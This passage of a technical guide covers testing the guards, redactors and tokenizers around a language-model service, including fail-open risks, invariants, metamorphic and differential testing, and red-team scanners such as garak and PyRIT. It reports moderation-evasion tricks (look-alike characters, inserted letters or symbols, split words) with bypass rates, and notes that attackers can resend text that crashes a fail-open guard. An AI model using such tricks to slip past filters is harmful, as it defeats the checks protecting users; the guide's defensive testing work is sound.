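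The design also has to specify which component performs each step. KeemenaSubwords' *Normalization and Offsets Contract*, written for a Julia tokenizer library, is a good example. A preprocessing package cleans the text, and the tokenizer then applies its own normalization once and returns the result as a string. The encoder takes that string with a setting that prevents further normalization, and all word and token positions refer to the same string.

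A developer can use hashes to check that the guard and the model read the same version of the text. The guard returns its verdict with a hash of the text it checked. Just before calling the model, the gateway decodes the tokens of the user's message, hashes the result and stops the request if the hashes differ. The guard should hash only what it read, so that the hashes differ if it cut off the end of a long message. This comparison works only with a tokenizer whose decoded output matches its input. It also misses reserved tokens, because they decode to the same characters as a marker typed as ordinary text.

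### Separate types for positions

Most programs store byte positions and code-point positions as plain integers, so a programmer can pass one in place of the other without getting a warning. The file *offset.rs* in anno, a Rust library for labelling names and other entities, defines a separate type for each. Code that passes a byte position to a function expecting a code-point position then fails to compile. An ordinary test would catch the mistake only if its text contained an accent or an emoji.

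People easily miscount bytes, and the file's documentation contains such an error. It places "€50" in "The café costs €50" at bytes 17–22, but the text before the euro sign takes 16 bytes, so the correct range is 16–21.

Code can also bypass these types. A programmer can build a code-point position from any integer, including one taken from a byte position. Another type in the file stores both kinds of position as plain integers, and the library can fill it from a byte range by assuming the text is ASCII. For "€50", it would record code points 16–21 instead of the correct 15–18. A stricter library would hide the integer and offer only conversions that require the text. In Python, a type checker such as mypy can enforce the same distinction before the program runs.

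Types don't record which text a position belongs to, so code with the LiteLLM bug would still have compiled. Each span therefore also needs an identifier for its text, which the program checks before slicing.

### What an interface has to state

When one program sends a position to another as JSON, the position loses its type, so the field names and documentation have to specify its unit. They also have to specify whether counting starts at 0 or 1, whether the end position is included, and which version of the text the positions refer to.

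KeemenaSubwords counts UTF-8 bytes from 1, as is usual in Julia. In the message "👍🏽 Call Ana at 555-0134", the phone number is at bytes 21–29 when counted from 0 and 22–30 when counted from 1. If masking code that counts from 0 received the range 22–30, it would leave the first 5 visible, even though both programs counted bytes.

The contract also covers tokens that have no text. When the library adds a marker, such as one for the start of the input, it gives the marker the position (0, 0), which can't be a real position when counting starts at 1. When the tokenizer finds a marker in the user's text and converts it to a special token, that token keeps its real position. A program can therefore detect the conversion by looking for special tokens with real positions.

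### Blocking or letting through

A component that fails open lets through text it cannot check, and one that fails closed blocks that text. Developers sometimes choose between the two without noticing, while writing code to prevent a crash.

Agent SDK's *agent-sdk-foundation 0.11.0*, a Rust library for building agents, includes a redactor that masks byte ranges but skips any range that starts or ends inside a character. One of the library's tests requires this behaviour. It runs the redactor on bytes 1–4 of "ab é", a range that ends halfway through the é, and passes only if the output is still "ab é". According to a comment in the code, skipping the range avoids leaking the bytes it covered, but the expected output contains all of them.

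The library's built-in detectors are supposed to return valid positions, so the problem mainly affects developers who add a detector that counts in another unit. A position inside a character is a sign of such a mismatch, so the redactor should withhold the message when it receives one.

A guard or a redactor should normally fail closed, while a component that only gathers statistics can fail open. Suppose a guard crashes on one message in 10,000 and the service receives a million a day. Failing closed turns away about 100 messages, nearly all from ordinary users. Failing open lets the same 100 through unchecked. Most messages are harmless, but anyone who discovers which text crashes the guard can send it every time.

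Failing closed causes little disruption in logging, because if the redactor fails, the program can record a message number and the error instead of the text. It is more disruptive in a chat service, especially if one malformed message crashes the whole guard and blocks everyone else's requests. The service should handle errors separately for each message and apply the same policy to timeouts as to crashes.

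### Invariants and the faults they catch

An invariant is a property that must hold for every input. Testers can check it without knowing the correct output in advance, which helps with text they didn't anticipate.

| Invariant | Fault that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Encoding a text and decoding the tokens returns the text | The tokenizer deletes or rewrites characters |
| The text at a reported span equals the reported value | Two programs use different units or different versions of the text |
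| Redacted output contains no part of a planted secret | The mask is in the wrong place or too short |
| Equivalent spellings get the same verdict | The filter compares text that nobody has normalized |
| A check of the whole reply agrees with a check of the streamed reply | The filter releases text too early or misses a word split between pieces |
| The tokens of a user's message include no reserved ID | The tokenizer converts markers quoted in the message |

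The encoding test can miss nearly all errors if it is run only on single words. *Morpheus* (2026), a study of Turkish tokenizers, reports that all but one of them reproduced isolated lowercase words perfectly. On running text, the BPE and Unigram tokenizers scored 98.7%, losing points to NFKC normalization, merged spaces and lost zero-width characters. WordPiece scored 24.2%, because it does not record whether a space came before a punctuation mark.

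Counting "unknown" tokens can't replace comparing the original text with the decoded text, because a tokenizer can delete characters without producing an unknown token. *A Corpus-Driven SentencePiece Unigram Tokenizer for Sindhi* (2026) reports that two existing tokenizers did this. One dropped emoji, Chinese, Cyrillic and mathematical symbols, and the other dropped single Latin letters from mixed-language text. The tokenizers that lost any characters lost less than 0.1% of them, but the losses affected up to 1.13% of sentences. The study applied NFKC to both texts before comparing them, which hides changes that NFKC itself makes, so a safety test should compare the raw strings.

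The guard's tokenizer needs this test as much as the main model's. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) found four tokenizers that did not return their input, all from encoders or translation models. Small guards are often built on encoders such as BERT.

A tokenizer can pass the test from text to tokens and back and still give the model the wrong tokens, because "peng" + "uin" decodes to "penguin" just as the canonical tokens do. The reverse test, from tokens to text and back, exposes such sequences. Hypothesis' *Another invariant to test for encoders* cautions that the reverse test can fail without any bug, since several encodings may represent the same data. A service that accepts token IDs can treat that failure as a sign that the sequence is non-canonical.

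The planted-secret test should search the output for fragments of the secret. Agent SDK's redactor once leaked a card number that was followed by an amount, because the detector checked the digits of both as one number and found no valid card. The regression test requires one detection, a redaction marker, and an output without the complete number 4111 1111 1111 1111. An output that hid only the last digit would pass that test, but searching for every run of four characters from the secret would catch the leak.

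### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, a developer states a property that code should satisfy, and a tool generates inputs to find a counterexample. *The Encode/Decode invariant*, an article about the Python testing tool Hypothesis, gives the example of a short program that compresses "aab" into two a's and one b. The program looks correct but crashes on the empty string because it tries to record a last letter that doesn't exist. A generator that includes the empty string finds this bug immediately.

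The public tests for tiktoken encode and decode eight fixed strings, then do the same with generated ones. Another test checks each token's position against a slow reference calculation that decodes longer and longer stretches of tokens and compares them with the text. The choice of generated strings matters as much as the property being tested. Hypothesis, for example, leaves out lone surrogates by default, so it would not find the strings that tiktoken repairs. A separate Rust package, also called tiktoken, tries 25,000 strings per test and deliberately includes emoji, Chinese, long runs of whitespace and text that resembles code.

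Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an AI agent write and run property-based tests for 100 Python packages. It filed 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% of them valid, at a cost of about $10 per valid bug. Its one reported bug in Hugging Face's tokenizers library was trivial, a missing parenthesis in a colour code. A more relevant bug was in an AWS toolkit, where a function meant to split a collection of data into chunks returned the first chunk every time. If a text splitter had this fault, a guard would check the opening of a document repeatedly and never reach the rest. A test can catch the fault by checking that the joined chunks, minus any overlap, match the original.

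### A test for misplaced masks

This pseudocode plants a phone number after several kinds of text and checks everything around the mask:

```
for before in ["", "café ", "👍🏽 ", "👍🏽👍🏽👍🏽👍🏽 ", "अनुच्छेद ", "ﷺ "]:
    start = normalize(before + "Phone: ")
    end = ". Thanks"
    result = redact(start + "555-0134" + end)
    assert result begins with start
    assert result finishes with end
    assert the part between them contains no digit
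```

Suppose the detector counts code points and the masking code counts UTF-16 code units. The test passes with the empty string and with "café ". With one thumbs-up emoji, the output is "👍🏽 Phone********34. Thanks", which no longer begins with the expected text. With four emoji, the whole number stays visible. The Hindi word catches code that confuses grapheme clusters with code points, and ﷺ catches a detector that applies NFKC internally and reports positions in the longer normalized text.

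The test has to call the real detector and the real masking code. A mock detector written in the same language as the masking code would probably count in the same unit and hide the mismatch. If the output is identical to the input, the detector may have missed the number, which is a different fault.

### Metamorphic testing

No formula gives the correct verdict on every message, so a developer cannot generate random text and check a guard's answers directly. Software testers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output and comparing the two outputs. If two messages differ only in how they encode é, a guard should give both the same verdict, whatever that verdict is. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) applies the method to sound.

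Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, used it to test text moderation. They examined 2,000 English and Chinese messages, found 121 toxic ones that users had altered to avoid moderation, and derived 11 kinds of change from them. They then applied these changes to messages a system had already labelled toxic, and counted an error whenever the altered message passed. The table gives the error rates for some of the changes when applied to abusive messages.

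| Change | Google | Baidu | Huawei | Academic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% | 91.2% |
| Inserted symbols | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 88.9% |
| Inserted letters | 72.7% | 12.1% | 56.2% | 88.9% |
| Space inside a word | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.6% |
| Harmless sentence added | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0.0% | 4.6% |

These services have had more than three years to change, so the rates are historical, but the pattern is still instructive. Baidu and Huawei resisted inserted symbols and spaces but not inserted letters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commercial systems clean the text before classifying it. A program can safely delete stray symbols, but it cannot identify which letters were inserted.

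The method works only if the change preserves the message's meaning. Otherwise, some of the "errors" would be correct verdicts. Two annotators rated the altered messages for toxicity and gave them an average of 4.51 out of 5. Unicode spellings that the standard defines as equivalent don't need such a check. If the gateway applies NFC, both spellings become the same string, and any difference in the verdict beyond the guard's normal randomness is a bug. For typing errors and look-alikes, a team can only measure the error rate and decide what level is acceptable.

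Failed tests can also become training data. Wang and colleagues added 300 of them to the training set of a BERT abuse classifier. Its error rates, which varied with the kind of change made to a message, fell from 12.0–81.4% to 0–5.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary messages fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. The second test used the same kinds of change as the training data, so it didn't measure how the classifier handles new ones. A team can test this by keeping a few kinds out of training.

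### Differential testing

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs that should agree and compares the results. llama.cpp's *test-tokenizer-0.sh* does this with a single file, which it tokenizes in Python and with llama.cpp. Another test, *test tokenizer random*, generates text for the same comparison. The notes on one update to this test list several tokenizer fixes, including one to a splitting pattern whose parts were in the wrong order.

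Zhang and Cao ran a much larger comparison while building a faster tokenizer. They encoded 3.8 billion web documents with 11 tokenizers, using both the reference software and a fast alternative called Gigatoken. Version 0.9.0 of Gigatoken produced different tokens in 558 of the 41.8 billion cases, or about one in 75 million. All 554 of the cases they kept involved a rare character that Gigatoken treated according to a newer version of Unicode. Testing a sample of a million documents would probably have found no differences, but testing a short list of recently added characters could have found them in seconds.

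They also tested fastokens, which saves time by reusing tokens from earlier in a conversation. It returned wrong tokens for 78 of 279 requests, each time by splitting a run of whitespace that the reference keeps whole. A fresh process tokenized the same text correctly, so a test that sends isolated messages would pass. The encoding test would also pass, because the wrong tokens still decode to the right text. Finding this fault requires replaying whole conversations in order and comparing the token IDs.

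When two programs disagree, either may be wrong. *WFDB-x* (2026), which rewrites an older C package for recorded medical signals in seven languages, offers a rule for finding the fault. It lay in the new code when only some of the seven versions differed from the C programs, and in the C programs when all seven agreed with one another but not with C, for example because C read memory it had already released. The developers added every difference to a permanent set of tests. A model's reference tokenizer, however, is right even when it looks mistaken, because the model was trained on the tokens it produced.

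### Test data

The Unicode Consortium publishes conformance files with each version of the standard. One lists strings with their correct result in all four normalization forms, and another marks where a program may break strings into grapheme clusters. If a team runs one version's files through every component, the failures show which components follow an older version. This would be a quick way to look for the kind of difference Zhang and Cao found.

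Real sentences contain character combinations that testing a list of single characters misses. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) reports that its tokenizer correctly reproduced all 206,448 sentences of a test set in 204 languages. Its guarantee covers only well-formed text and tokens that the encoder produced, so lone surrogates and a model's own output need separate tests. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) compared hashes for 1,000 sentences in 11 languages of the Indian subcontinent, some with mixed scripts and emoji, and all matched. Even when 1,000 random sentences produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is about 3,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily messages.

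*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) provides 16 automatic checks of a tokenizer, including whether it covers every byte and how it handles combining marks. It also measures the share of characters that are wrong after text is encoded and decoded. If many texts fail to match the original exactly but almost no characters are wrong, the usual cause is a small systematic change such as normalization. A high share of wrong characters suggests a more basic fault. Such checks are most useful early, since Meister had already trained models with one of the study's own tokenizers before discovering that it lacked some of the 256 bytes.

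For redaction, the text before each planted secret should vary more than the secret itself. Placing the same phone number after a hundred different openings tests whether the redactor gets positions right, whereas putting a hundred different numbers at the start of a message tests the detector. Some secrets should also be split across chunks or streamed pieces, at every possible point. The eight-character number 555-0134 can be cut in two at only seven places, so a test can try them all.

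### Automated scanners

Scanners test the assembled system from outside. garak sends a large collection of prepared prompts and scores the replies automatically. PyRIT, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, can rewrite each test prompt with converters that change its encoding or spelling. A team can use these converters to run metamorphic tests on a whole application, comparing the reply to a prompt with the reply to its converted version.

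A scanner that checks only the replies cannot identify which component produced a result. If the input filter misses an altered prompt but the main model refuses it, the test passes, and the team may not discover the gap until it changes models. Reading each component's verdict from the logs during the scan reveals such gaps. Scanners also won't detect a misplaced mask in a log unless the team adds a check for it, because the reply to the user may be normal.

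### Signals in production

Some faults appear only with real traffic, so the service should count a few things continuously. It can do this without storing the messages.

If a model's decoded output contains many more replacement characters (�) than usual, a program is probably decoding tokens one at a time. A single � is weaker evidence, because a user can paste one into a message. A working redactor should never produce a span whose text differs from the reported value, so even one deserves an alert. A service can also count the messages that a guard read only in part and those that passed because a component failed open.

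The number of characters per token, which Zychlinski and Kainan use to detect encoded prompts, can also serve as a health check. A sudden change in the average for all English traffic probably means that somebody has deployed the wrong tokenizer. The service should track each language separately, because otherwise a surge in Arabic traffic will shift the overall average and look like a fault.

The most troubling faults leave all these signals normal. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a clinical text classifier whose tokenizer was missing from its folder. The loading software raised no error and supplied a five-token vocabulary instead. The classifier's predictions then depended on how common each category was rather than on what the text meant, yet its probabilities were valid and its results consistent. The researchers first mistook this for a badly trained model and discovered the cause only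 because the results contradicted an earlier measurement.

A guard in this condition would pass several of the invariants because it would give nearly every message the same verdict. Equivalent spellings would get matching verdicts, and its checks of whole and streamed replies would agree. The remedy is for the service to run a small set of messages with known verdicts, some safe and some unsafe, whenever a guard starts. Checking the vocabulary size and the tokenizer file's hash at startup would have caught the missing file directly.

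### What the tests miss and when to repeat them

Components can agree and still be wrong. A guard may receive the same text as the model and still misclassify it. Two programs that use the same library can make the same mistake, which a differential test between them won't detect. Metamorphic tests cover only the changes that somebody listed, and people trying to evade a filter keep inventing others.

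The tests with fixed answers take seconds, so developers can run them after every code change. They should run the full set after any change to a model, tokenizer file, chat template, serving program or text library, and after upgrading the programming language, which can bring new Unicode tables. Long random tests can run overnight and save every failing input for developers to add to the fixed tests.

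Hosted services need their own test schedule, because a provider can replace a model or a detector without telling its customers. A team can send these services the known messages and the planted phone number every hour. If the results change, the team can hold back new releases of its own software until they match again.
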